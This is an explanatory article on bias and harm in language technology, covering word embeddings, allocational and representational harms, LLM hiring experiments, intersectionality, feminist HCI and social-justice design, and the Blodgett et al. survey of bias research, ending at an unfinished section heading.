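# Feminist HCI and social justice approaches to bias and harm in language technology

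## Bias and harm in language technology: the basic ideas

Language technology is software that analyses or produces human language, such as search engines, machine translators, speech recognisers, résumé screeners and chatbots. Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field behind it. Nearly all of these systems now learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and that text reflects its writers' habits and prejudices as well as their grammar. Since the mid-2010s, many studies have measured which of these habits and prejudices the systems reproduce, usually under the heading of "bias". Feminist human-computer interaction, a programme that the design researcher Shaowen Bardzell named in 2010, and social-justice design both start from the people who use these systems or are affected by them. Both treat bias as a question of power and values as well as statistics.

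### How a language system learns from text

Most current systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve at some task. Plain text is usable for training because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea from the linguistics of the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia. The word "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. Someone who knew no English could tell from these counts that "cherry" and "digital" belong to different subjects.

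A word embedding compresses this information into one fairly short list of numbers per word, usually between 50 and 1,000 of them. The program word2vec, from 2013, starts by giving every word random numbers. It then takes two words that really do stand close together in the text, such as "apricot" and "jam", and pairs "apricot" with a few random words as well, such as "Tolstoy". For each pair it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the dot product, c·w, and the program converts it into a probability that the two words are neighbours:

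P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

It adjusts the numbers slightly so that this probability rises for "apricot" and "jam" and falls for "apricot" and "Tolstoy", then moves on to the next pair. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answers come from the text itself. After enough passes, words with similar neighbours have similar lists of numbers. Researchers compare two words by the cosine, which is the dot product of their lists divided by the product of the lists' magnitudes. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means that writers use the words more similarly.

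This procedure does not separate facts about language from facts about society. If journalists mention women near words for housework more often than near words for software, the numbers for "woman" end up closer to those for housework. In 2016, for example, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took word2vec embeddings built from news text, subtracted the list for "man" from the list for "computer programmer", and added the list for "woman". The closest occupation to the result was "homemaker".

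A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, uses embeddings to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, give the opening "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Another of their examples is the opening "The professor said that". A model trained on text in which "he" repeatedly follows this phrase may come to associate professors only with men, and will then write about male professors.

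Developers call this stage pretraining, and several more follow. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of requests and good responses. In preference alignment, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model towards the chosen one. Most recently, they have added training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The social patterns in a chatbot's output can therefore come from several sources. Jurafsky and Martin point out that authors from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of the training text, and that filters for toxic material often flag harmless writing in African American English. The people who rate answers also bring their own views of what makes a good answer.

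### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the difference between what a method yields on average and the true value. For example, a telephone poll that reaches only landlines will overestimate the average age of the population, however many people it calls. Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, trace this statistical usage to Ronald Fisher. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, focused a well-known 2017 keynote on the gap between this technical sense and the effects of machine learning on different populations (Gizmodo, 2017).

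"Bias" can also mean a learned association, such as the one between "programmer" and "man". This is closer to the word's older meaning of a slant, which players of bowls used for the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Ghosh and Wilson argue that having a slant is like having an opinion, and that nobody can remove all slant from a body of text.

Bias can also mean an unfair effect on people. In their classic 1996 definition, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others.

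A system can be biased in one of these senses but not another. Nikhil Garg and colleagues built embeddings from historical texts and found that the cosines between occupation words and women's names tracked the actual percentage of women in those occupations across the twentieth century. Such an association may involve little statistical error, since it reflects the labour market fairly well, but still be bad to build into a hiring tool. Similarly, if a company discriminated in the past, a program that predicts without error which applicants it would have hired repeats the discrimination.

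Using the single word "bias" for different problems causes trouble. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) lists several findings that researchers have all reported as "racial bias". In one, the embeddings of African American names lie closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. In another, software that rates the emotion of a sentence gives different scores when the name in it changes. In a third, toxicity detectors rate tweets as more offensive when they contain features of African American English. The first two findings concern how a system represents people mentioned in a text, while the third concerns people who write, whose posts a platform might take down as a result.

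### From a measured association to a harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas and colleagues proposed classifying the consequences of systems rather than their behaviours, and most later work has adopted their two categories. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between groups, for example when a résumé screener turns down qualified women for engineering jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that it exists. A chatbot that tells a user bisexuality is not real causes a representational harm, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan.

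A single flaw can cause both representational and allocational harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a system with skewed word representations that reinforces stereotypes about who is capable of technical work. The system also misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers, so universities overlook them when hiring. Poor performance for some groups is harder to classify. Speech recognition, for example, makes more mistakes with older speakers and with speakers of African American English. Blodgett and colleagues count such differences as representational harm, whereas *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts them in a separate category, quality-of-service harm, and notes that they may lead to the other two kinds.

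An association measured in embeddings can hurt someone only after somebody builds the embeddings into a product, the product produces or decides something because of the association, and that result reaches a person. Each step can fail or can change the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin come close to treating the association itself as a harm when they offer the link between African American names and unpleasant words in embeddings as an example of representational harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, calls what such measurements pick up a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm.

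Two recent experiments on hiring show that measuring a model's bias does not establish how much harm it causes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name and asked whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured typically white names over typically Black ones by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen models from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The older model also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models with gender results favoured women.

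In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different cues to gender and ethnicity. They had five models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added on purpose, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The recommended jobs differed much less by gender.

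Judged only by interview decisions, newer models mostly favour women, but judged only by salaries, models favour men. These results do not contradict each other, because the two experiments used different prompts and only some of the same models. Both were also simulations, so no real applicant gained or lost anything. Evidence of allocational harm would have to come from an employer's actual decisions made with such a system. Plaintiffs are trying to provide that evidence in a case against Workday, a maker of screening software. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the company must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

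The distance between bias and harm is shorter for representational harm, and there may be none once a system has produced its text. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what an utterance does, such as stereotyping a group, from its effects in the world. They argue that one of those effects, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, happens when the system generates the output. Changes in what readers believe or feel may come later. This explains why a slur can be wrong even if it doesn't upset its target. It also makes the harm hard to check independently, since the evidence for the entrenchment is the output itself. Even on this view, a cosine between two lists of numbers is not a representational harm, because it is not an output.

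### Who uses the system, and for what

If harm depends on what happens after the measurement, someone has to study how people use the technology. Human-computer interaction (HCI), a field that took shape in the early 1980s, studies how people use computers and how computers affect them. Its researchers interview people, watch them at work, run experiments and test prototypes. The early chatbot ELIZA shows why this is necessary, because no analysis of its sentences alone would have predicted how people responded to it. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by simple text substitution. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people became so involved with it that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

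Design research overlaps with HCI. Design researchers make things such as prototypes, workshop exercises and fictional products to learn what a technology could be and what people would want from it. Both fields rely on use cases, which describe who uses a system, for what purpose and in what situation. In one use case, a recruiter sorts three hundred applications for a nursing post. In another, possibly involving the same model, a nurse who left school at sixteen asks a chatbot to improve her application. A team that writes down only the recruiter's use case will test for the recruiter's problems and may miss the nurse's.

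### Which groups to compare

Every claim about bias between groups also depends on how the groups are defined. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), makes the most influential argument on this point. It examines how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged layoffs by seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It refused to let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex claims and told them to pursue the race claim in another lawsuit.

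Other courts made what looks like the opposite mistake. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* the court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She could then use statistics only on Black women, and there were too few of them to prove discrimination. In *Payne v Travenol* Black women proved racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court had not let them represent Black men and would not extend the remedy to the men.

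Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an accident may be caused by cars from one direction or several. Black women may be discriminated against as women, as Black people, as both at once, or in a way specific to Black women that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Intersectionality is the claim that forms of disadvantage combine into harms that none of them explains alone.

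Software tests that compare one attribute at a time can miss gaps between groups defined by two. Suppose a screener handles 100 applicants from each of four groups and passes 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women both pass at 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. An audit that checks gender and race separately would find no gap, although Black women pass at two-thirds the rate of white women. Real results can follow this pattern. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. Splitting the groups further helps but leaves fewer cases in each, which was Moore's difficulty in court. White men also do as badly as Black women in the invented example, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the two shortfalls are equally serious, since that depends on what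 else happens to each group outside the screener.

"Gender" needs similar care because work on language uses the word for three different things. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes and anatomy. Social gender covers the identities people hold and the roles and expectations that others attach to them. Grammatical gender is a way of sorting nouns, and it often has nothing to do with people. The French word for "table" is feminine, and the German word for "girl", *Mädchen*, is neuter. These meanings are easy to confuse. An embedding built from French text will place feminine nouns near feminine articles, which a careless tester could mistake for a stereotype. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English often has to use one or the other, and the training text tends to determine which.

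Most tests of "gender bias" use names and pronouns as stand-ins for people and usually allow only two genders. Keita and colleagues state that their résumés use only "she/her" or "he/him" and so leave out nonbinary candidates. Blodgett and colleagues cite work by Cao and Daumé on programs that match pronouns to the people they refer to. Some of these programs assume that everyone is either a man or a woman. That error is in the design before any data comes in, and comparing error rates for men and women would not find it.

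The standard test for bias is to sort people or texts into groups, set a right answer for each case, and compare error rates between the groups. Someone must first choose the groups, the right answers and the output to be scored, and the error rates cannot show whether those choices were good. What do feminist and social-justice approaches add that this test does not?

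## What feminist HCI and social-justice design ask of researchers

Researchers who take feminist and social-justice approaches ask who made the choices behind a bias test and whose experience those choices drew on. Their reasons for asking come from a theory of knowledge that predates language technology. Suppose a company wants to know whether its toxicity detector is fair. It could compare error rates, but that would take the labels "toxic" and "harmless" as given. A feminist researcher would also ask who wrote the labels, whether those people spoke the dialect of the posts, and who is harmed when the detector is wrong.

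### Standpoint theory and the "marginal" user

Feminist critics of science first objected that researchers studied only men and applied the results to everyone, and they asked researchers to study women too (Biglia and Bonet i Martí, 2017). They soon concluded that including women was not enough and that they also had to question the researcher's position. A tester who adds women's names to a bias benchmark has met the first demand, but may never have asked who decided what the benchmark measures.

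Standpoint theory, as Bardzell (2010) presents it in *Feminist HCI*, holds that all attempts at knowledge are socially situated and that some situations are better starting points than others. The argument for the second claim is that male-dominated societies assign women roles with different access to resources, that people in different roles learn different things, and that these societies suppress what women know. A researcher who begins from women's experience can therefore notice assumptions that go unexamined in the dominant account.

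In *Frameworking for a Community-led Feminist Ethics*, Henriques, Nicolau and Montague (2023) follow the philosopher Sandra Harding in holding that people achieve a standpoint through political engagement and do not get one simply by belonging to a demographic group. On this view, a company cannot acquire a feminist standpoint just by hiring a woman and asking for her opinion.

Bardzell applies the theory to HCI's central concept, the user, who in her view "remains genderless". Evaluators routinely controlled for gender in usability tests but knew little about whether it should change a design. If some people's knowledge is useful but neglected, designers have a reason to seek those people out. She calls this new subject of research the "marginal" user.

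Bardzell says little about who counts as marginal, but her discussion of tax software helps clarify the question. She argues that every design projects an "ideal user". TurboTax, for example, is designed for someone with a certain knowledge of tax, a certain kind of income and a certain amount of free time. It may fail people who understand the tax code much less, or much more, than that user does. Both groups are marginal to the design, but a tax expert is hardly marginalised in society. Standpoint theory gives researchers a reason to start with socially marginalised people, while ordinary usability gives them a reason to study anyone whom the design fits badly. These two groups overlap, and Bardzell does not separate them.

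### Six qualities of a feminist design

Bardzell proposes six qualities a design can have: pluralism, participation, advocacy, ecology, embodiment and self-disclosure. She concedes that none is unique to feminism but argues that the combination characterises feminist interaction. Her examples include washing machines and kitchen cabinets, but each quality also has fairly clear implications for a language system.

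Pluralism means resisting any single, universal point of view. Whirlpool based its "World Washer" on one general model of clothes and washing, and the machine ruined saris in south India. The designers of Rangoli, a phonebook for people in rural India who read little, began by studying how villagers kept phone numbers in paper notepads. Their phonebook has nine coloured pages of nine icons each, so users can reach any of 81 contacts with two key presses. A pluralist translation program might offer both a "he" and a "she" version of a Turkish sentence about a doctor, instead of choosing one based on its training text.

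The case for participation rests on the claim that "knowers are not substitutable for one another". Researchers can replace one suitable participant with another in a laboratory experiment, but in design a particular person may contribute something nobody else would. Scandinavian projects that grew out of the labour politics of the 1960s and 1970s brought workers and managers into the design of workplace systems. For a toxicity detector, participation would mean that people whose posts it removes help write the definition of toxicity, rather than only rate posts against a definition the company has already written.

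Advocacy means trying to bring about a better society while questioning one's own authority to say what that is. For example, a nurse who left school at sixteen might ask a chatbot to improve her job application. If the chatbot rewrites it in standard professional English, she may get an interview, but the chatbot has also reinforced the expectation that put her at a disadvantage. If it leaves her style alone on principle, she may not get the interview.

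Bardzell illustrates ecology, which covers a design's effects on everyone around it, with the Hoosier cabinet, an early twentieth-century American kitchen cabinet with a pull-out work surface and a built-in flour sifter. Manufacturers sold it to families whose servants were leaving for factory jobs. It saved work, but an advertisement put the words "The best servant in your house" over a picture of a woman standing in front of it. Bardzell interprets this to mean that the woman who once had a servant in her kitchen had become the servant herself. An ecological study of the nurse's chatbot would include the recruiters, who may respond to many polished applications by buying screening software.

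Embodiment means attending to bodies, gender identity, sexuality, pleasure and emotion, which early HCI left out when it treated users as information processors. Bodies directly affect speech recognition, because voices age and some people stammer. For a text chatbot, embodiment would be a reason to avoid a blanket filter on sexual words, which also blocks ordinary questions about health and relationships.

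A system has the quality of self-disclosure if it shows users what it has assumed about them. Amazon's recommendations came with a link, "Fix this recommendation", that showed which purchase had prompted each one. Bardzell, who studies sexuality, used it after Amazon began to show her erotica on a computer she used at work. A chatbot could likewise show a user that it had assumed she was a beginner or a non-native speaker, and let her correct it. This is technically harder than identifying a past purchase, because a language model can respond to cues in someone's wording without storing any statement about her that a developer could display.

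### Critique, design and method

Bardzell distinguishes two ways feminism can contribute to design. Critique-based contributions analyse existing designs to expose their unintended consequences, as her reading of the Hoosier cabinet does. Generative contributions use feminist ideas during the design process to find needs, suggest solutions and set criteria for testing prototypes. She thought critique was already well established in neighbouring fields, and that HCI should develop the generative kind because its practitioners make things. Yolande Strengers and colleagues later applied feminist HCI to text generation.

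A critique needs evidence that the consequence it identifies is real, while a generative contribution needs evidence that the resulting design serves people better and that the feminist input contributed to that improvement. Bardzell's positive examples, including Rangoli, cannot show this contribution because they existed before her framework. They illustrate the framework's qualities but do not show whether a team that sets out to follow those qualities makes better designs.

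A year later, Bardzell and Bardzell (2011) turned from designs to research in *Towards a feminist HCI methodology*. They argue that feminist social scientists have found ways to pursue scientific and moral aims together "with equal rigor". They separate three levels, which Henriques and colleagues adopt. An epistemology is a theory of how people know things and for whom, a method is a technique for collecting or analysing data, and a methodology connects the two so that the methods suit the epistemology.

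By this account, no technique is feminist in itself, since a company can interview women simply to sell them more subscriptions. Feminist researchers have mostly preferred interviews, focus groups and participatory methods, but a comparison of error rates can also belong to a feminist methodology if the researchers can justify which groups they compare, what they count as a correct answer and how the result is used.

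### From the user to the social structure

Bardzell's qualities mostly describe designs and the process of making them. In *Social Justice-Oriented Interaction Design*, Dombrowski, Harmon and Fox (2016) start from how a society distributes benefits, burdens, power and opportunity. They take six dimensions of justice from the South African political theorist H.P.P. Lötter and turn each into a design strategy.

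| Strategy | What designers aim at | Example in Dombrowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Long-term change in the structures that produce inequality | Tools for activist groups instead of individual consumers |
| Recognition | Identifying an unjust practice and the people it hurts most | Hollaback, where people share stories of street harassment |
| Reciprocity | Fairer relationships between groups | An online market through which urban farmers could sell to upscale restaurants at a fair price |
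| Enablement | Opportunities for people to develop their own capacities | A public display on which neighbours share how they manage to eat healthily |
| Distribution | A fair share of benefits and burdens | An information system that helps non-profit organisations get food to people who lack it |
| Accountability | Holding responsible those who cause or unduly profit from oppression | Turkopticon, where online workers review employers |

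Turkopticon is the example closest to language technology. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace for small online tasks, and language researchers have long used it to get text labelled cheaply. Workers there could not review employers, although employers could review them, and many felt that employers rejected their work arbitrarily. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built a system that collects workers' reviews of employers and shows them to other workers. It cannot make an employer pay, but it helps workers decide which jobs to accept.

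An open invitation is often not enough to make a process fair. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a programme in Portland that gave community groups money to improve their streets. At first almost all the applicants came from a few affluent neighbourhoods, where people had heard of the programme and had time for the paperwork. The city reached other neighbourhoods only after it started seeking them out. A web form for reporting biased chatbot answers would probably have the same problem.

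They also ask designers to personally commit to conflict, to reflexivity (examining how one's own position shapes the work) and to an explicit ethical and political stance. On conflict, they cite Irani's study of hackathons, where participants shut out people who seemed too "political" because disagreement slowed the project. They argue that social justice need not be left-wing, since libertarians and utilitarians also have theories of justice. That is true, but many libertarians would reject the distribution strategy outright, so the framework is less neutral than this suggests.

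### Design justice and data feminism

Design justice aims to give communities control of the outcome, which goes further than consulting them. Its best-known theorist is Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose 2020 book *Design Justice* quotes principles drawn up by the Design Justice Network, a group of designers and activists. Under these principles, a designer should put a design's effect on a community above their own intentions, act as "a facilitator rather than an expert", and look for what already works before making anything new.

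P2P Foundation's *Notes on Design Justice and Digital Technologies* gives two reasons for working this way. The moral reason is that people have a claim to democratic participation in design, and historically marginalised communities should be at the centre of it. The practical reason is that the resulting products will work better for everyone in the long run. This second reason is a prediction and could be false in a particular case. A speech recogniser built around a small community's dialect might not help anyone else, but the community's moral claim would be just as strong.

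Data feminism, which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out in a 2020 book, is about data more than products. Under its seven principles, researchers analyse how power works and contest it where it is unequal. They question binaries such as man and woman and the rankings behind them, and treat feeling and bodily experience as sources of knowledge. They also examine the circumstances that produced the data, combine many perspectives, and credit everyone whose labour went into the work. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates these principles for AI and suggests two more, on environmental impact and consent. The labour principle covers the workers in Kenya who screened offensive material for ChatGPT. Under the consent principle, researchers would question the use of social media posts and family photographs as training data without their creators' knowledge.

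The biggest change from the book is the attention to corporate power, since few organisations can now afford to train a large model. Klein and D'Ignazio also call AI systems "status quo machines", because the systems are trained on data from an unequal past and tend to produce what is most probable. This describes pretraining better than it describes a finished chatbot. The newer models in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues did not favour white names, so a model's decisions need not repeat past discrimination. Klein and D'Ignazio's argument about who decides how to train the models still applies, since companies also made the training choices that came after pretraining.

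### Improving a system or opposing it

These programmes agree that technology embodies values but disagree about what to do with a system that harms people. Software that rates prospective tenants is a good test case. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, it relies on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores that are often of poor quality, and disproportionately hurts people of colour.

One response is to improve the software by cleaning up the records, comparing errors by race and, in the spirit of self-disclosure, showing each applicant what lowered her score. Klein and D'Ignazio would rather change whom the technology serves. Landlords can find out almost everything about their tenants, while tenants learn very little about their landlords, so they want systems that build tenants' power. Such a system could show a landlord's history of unfair evictions. They also insist on the freedom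 to reject AI altogether. Dombrowski and colleagues similarly tell designers to consider whether design is an appropriate response.

Keyes, Hoy and Drouhard (2019), in *Human-Computer Insurrection*, take the most radical position. They propose an "anarchist HCI" in which every relationship of power must be justified, and they believe that neither capitalism nor the state can be. On this view, the landlord's power over the tenant would need justifying however accurate the software was. They want researchers to build small self-governing alternatives now, and they complain that critical work in HCI usually leaves its politics implicit. Bardzell, by contrast, writes that she is not proposing "a radical departure" from existing practice.

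People often combine these positions. In an interview for HASTAC's *Collaborative Book Review* (2022), Costanza-Chock describes a group of employees at large technology companies who try to bring at least some design justice principles into firms whose values they may not share. D'Ignazio and activists who document killings of women and girls built a classifier together to find relevant news articles. The activists wanted the help but refused full automation, partly because they regard reading and recording each case as a way to honour the dead.

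The disagreement is partly about facts. A fairer tenant screener might prevent wrongful rejections this year and also make landlords more willing to rely on screening. The choice between improving such tools and opposing them depends heavily on which effect is larger, and none of these works measures that.

### What Black feminist work adds

In her account of standpoint theory, Bardzell writes of "women's viewpoints" largely as if women were one group, and she mentions race mainly as something HCI has yet to take up. Black feminists had objected to such generalizations about women long before. The Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston, wrote in 1977 of "interlocking systems of oppression", and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins later described a "matrix of domination".

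Klein and D'Ignazio draw on this tradition, which also includes Crenshaw's work, to bring race and class into the analysis of gender and to look for the structures that cause disadvantage. Bias tests have mostly adopted only the additional categories. A test that splits applicants by race and gender can show that Black women pass a screener less often than any other group, but it cannot explain why employers' past decisions produced that pattern or who gains from it. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda recommends asking "the other question", which means looking for sexism in a practice that seems racist, and vice versa.

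Black women have also changed how researchers gather evidence about AI. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, used her own face to show how badly facial recognition software worked on people like her, and connected its errors to its use by police departments. Klein and D'Ignazio call this demonstration an "evocative audit". Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru also used a conventional method, comparing the accuracy of commercial face-analysis systems across groups. Buolamwini's experience helped her decide where to look, and the measurements let people who did not share it check the result.

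Klein and D'Ignazio see a pattern in which institutions believe Black women only once someone from a dominant group agrees. Their example is LAION, a large public collection of images and captions. Teams led by Black women documented misogyny, racism and pornography in it, but its makers withdrew it only after researchers at Stanford published similar work. This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Stanford researchers had identified images of child sexual abuse, which put far greater legal pressure on the makers. The pattern may well be real, but establishing it would take a comparison of similar findings by different teams.

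### Three objections

Bardzell acknowledges that designers who use advocacy to change harmful arrangements "run the risk of imposing their own values", while designers who serve people's existing needs may perpetuate those arrangements. She responds by asking designers to question their own position and share the decision through participation. Dombrowski and colleagues add that designers' values influence the result in any case, so it is better to state them openly.

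These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Somebody still has to choose the participants, and participants disagree. Some nurses would want the chatbot to make them sound like everyone else, while others would find that insulting. Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge, citing Mona Sloane and colleagues, that participation can be tokenistic or come too late to change anything. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that outsiders who present themselves as allies can end up strengthening the arrangements they oppose. Participation can still give people who would live with a design a chance to refuse it, provided the designers agree beforehand to accept a refusal.

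Another objection is that situated knowledge leads to relativism. If every view depends on the viewer's position, there seems to be no reason to trust the marginalised view more than the dominant one. Standpoint theory as Bardzell states it is not relativist, since it holds that some starting points are better than others. She criticises universal designs partly for failing by the standards of science, as the World Washer did when it tore saris, regardless of what its designers believed. She also says her argument is not "against usability testing or other scientific strategies".

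Starting with the people a system fails is a sensible way to find faults, which others can then check for by ordinary means, as with Buolamwini's work. Klein and D'Ignazio go further, saying that the most complete knowledge comes from combining perspectives "with priority given to local, Indigenous, and experiential ways of knowing". That priority is easy to defend when deciding where to look, but it needs a separate argument when two accounts of the same facts conflict, because people can be wrong about the causes of their own experience. For example, a job applicant may know that she has been rejected forty times but not whether software or a recruiter was responsible.

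Finally, the qualities may be too general to decide a design, and they can conflict. Pluralism suggests that a speech recogniser should work for a marginalised dialect, which requires recordings of people who speak it. Yet Klein and D'Ignazio describe a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also those most endangered by it. An undocumented migrant might want software that understands her speech but have good reason not to give a company recordings of her voice. Bardzell's list provides no way to decide which consideration should take priority.

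Dombrowski and colleagues accept the generality and do not prescribe steps, because they think the right action depends on the situation. Dombrowski (2017) says the practical difference lies in whom designers work with, how they determine an acceptable outcome and what questions they ask. General criteria can also rule out bad options without identifying the best one. For example, pluralism would have been reason enough for Whirlpool's designers to visit India before they shipped the machine. The qualities work better as questions to raise during a project, or when choosing which uses to study, than as a way to rank finished designs.

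### Cited more often than used

In 2020, Shruthi Chivukula and Colin Gray studied 70 papers that used the term "feminist HCI" and cited Bardzell's 2010 paper. They found that researchers cited her framework widely but rarely used it, and that most engagement with feminist theory was superficial. Jill Dimond, however, built her work with Hollaback on feminist HCI, and D'Ignazio and colleagues used it in a project on breast pumps.

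This is good evidence of academic habits up to 2020, but weaker evidence of whether the framework works, because a designer who uses the qualities at a company may never publish a paper, and researchers may neglect a good tool. It does mean there are few cases from which to judge the results.

No later count of the same kind appears to exist. The nearest parallel is *Cruising Queer HCI on the DL* (2024), a review of how papers at major HCI venues discuss LGBTQ+ people. Since 2014, the number of papers substantially about them has grown linearly, while mentions have grown exponentially. Passing references have therefore outpaced detailed work there too, although the review did not cover whether authors used Bardzell's framework.

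Some researchers have responded by trying to make feminist HCI easier to apply. Chivukula's *Feminisms through Design* offers a practical proposal for researchers, practitioners and educators. A worksheet based on it, EduCHI's *Exploring Feminisms Through Design in HCI Education* (2022), lists four starting points: knowledge, methodology, self and community, and the artefact. These are at least as general as Bardzell's six qualities, so they may be more useful to a teacher starting a discussion than to a team choosing between two prototypes.

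Sena et al. (2026) went further towards a usable tool in *A Guide and Evaluation of Feminist HCI Guidelines*. They collected existing guidelines through a systematic literature search, turned them into a structured guide for interface design, and assessed it with the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire-based measure of whether people find a tool useful and easy to use. Acceptance matters for a framework that so few people have applied, but designers may like a guide that doesn't help their users. A stronger test would be to give the guide to some teams but not others, then have the people the designs are meant to serve compare the results.

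## What surveys of the bias literature found

Proponents of feminist HCI and social-justice design ask researchers to say whom a system harms and why that counts as harm. Several teams have checked whether researchers who study bias in language technology do this. They collected published papers and coded them, asking the same questions of each paper and sorting the answers into categories. Such a survey is good evidence of what researchers write and measure, but it cannot show whether any system has hurt anyone, because it contains no observations of the people affected.

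### Motives and methods in 146 papers

Most later surveys build on the one that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2020. Blodgett's team searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for "bias" or "fairness" and then followed citations to and from the papers they found. They left out work on speech, work on unrelated meanings of "bias", and studies that use language software to measure prejudice in society, such as Garg and colleagues' work on historical texts. Of the remaining 146 papers, 54 concerned embeddings and only 8 concerned machine translation.

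They coded each paper once for its motivation (the problem its authors gave as their reason for the work) and once for its technique (what the authors measured or tried to reduce).

| Category | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behaviour and language typical of a group | 47 | 42 |
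| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper can count in several rows, so the columns add up to more than 146. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four had a way to measure or reduce it. More papers had a technique for measuring or reducing stereotyping than gave stereotyping as a reason for the research. About 16% of the papers named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocational one, usually a résumé filter that would pick up the stereotype. Many of these papers used the imagined filter to justify what they measured, without testing a filter.

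Blodgett and colleagues also looked for normative reasoning, which is reasoning about what is good or harmful. They found that 32% of the papers had no apparent normative concern and were often about system performance instead. One example is a machine translation paper whose authors observe that translations are better for sentences about men or with stereotypical gender roles. Blodgett and colleagues contrast it with a paper whose authors say a text classifier should not base its predictions on words such as "gay" or "black".

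The distinction between these two examples is slight. A reader could easily take the first as a complaint on behalf of women, whose sentences come out worse. The 32% therefore depends on how much a coder infers from what authors leave unsaid. The gap between 30 and 4 is more reliable, since it is usually clear from a paper whether its authors measured a decision about jobs or loans.

Nearly all the papers looked for the source of bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its training data. Few examined earlier choices, such as the instructions given to the people who label the data. As an exception, Maarten Sap and colleagues told some annotators about possible dialect differences before asking them to label tweets for toxicity. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets with features of African American English offensive. The labels serve as the correct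 answers in tests of toxicity detectors, so changing the instructions can change which detector looks fair.

### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues first recommend that NLP researchers draw on fields such as sociolinguistics, which study how language helps keep some groups above others. Researchers would then ask which ways of writing a system treats as normal. For example, NLP papers often call informal writing "noisy text" and try to "normalise" it, and Blodgett and colleagues wonder whether "good" language sometimes just means language that existing software handles easily. They also want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, without having to point to a hypothetical use such as résumé filtering.

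Their second recommendation is to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to spell out the values behind this judgment even when they seem obvious. They cite Bardzell and Bardzell's paper on feminist methodology and Keyes and colleagues' anarchist one in support. The third is to study how affected communities use and experience language technology, and to question the power that technologists have over them. They argue that better data and models do not change that power, because technologists still decide what to deploy and nobody asks whether the system should exist. They apply all three recommendations to the case of African American English.

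These recommendations require very different amounts of effort. An author can follow the second by adding a paragraph, while the third may require years of work with people who have little reason to trust a software researcher. The second may well catch on sooner for that reason.

### How the papers define gender

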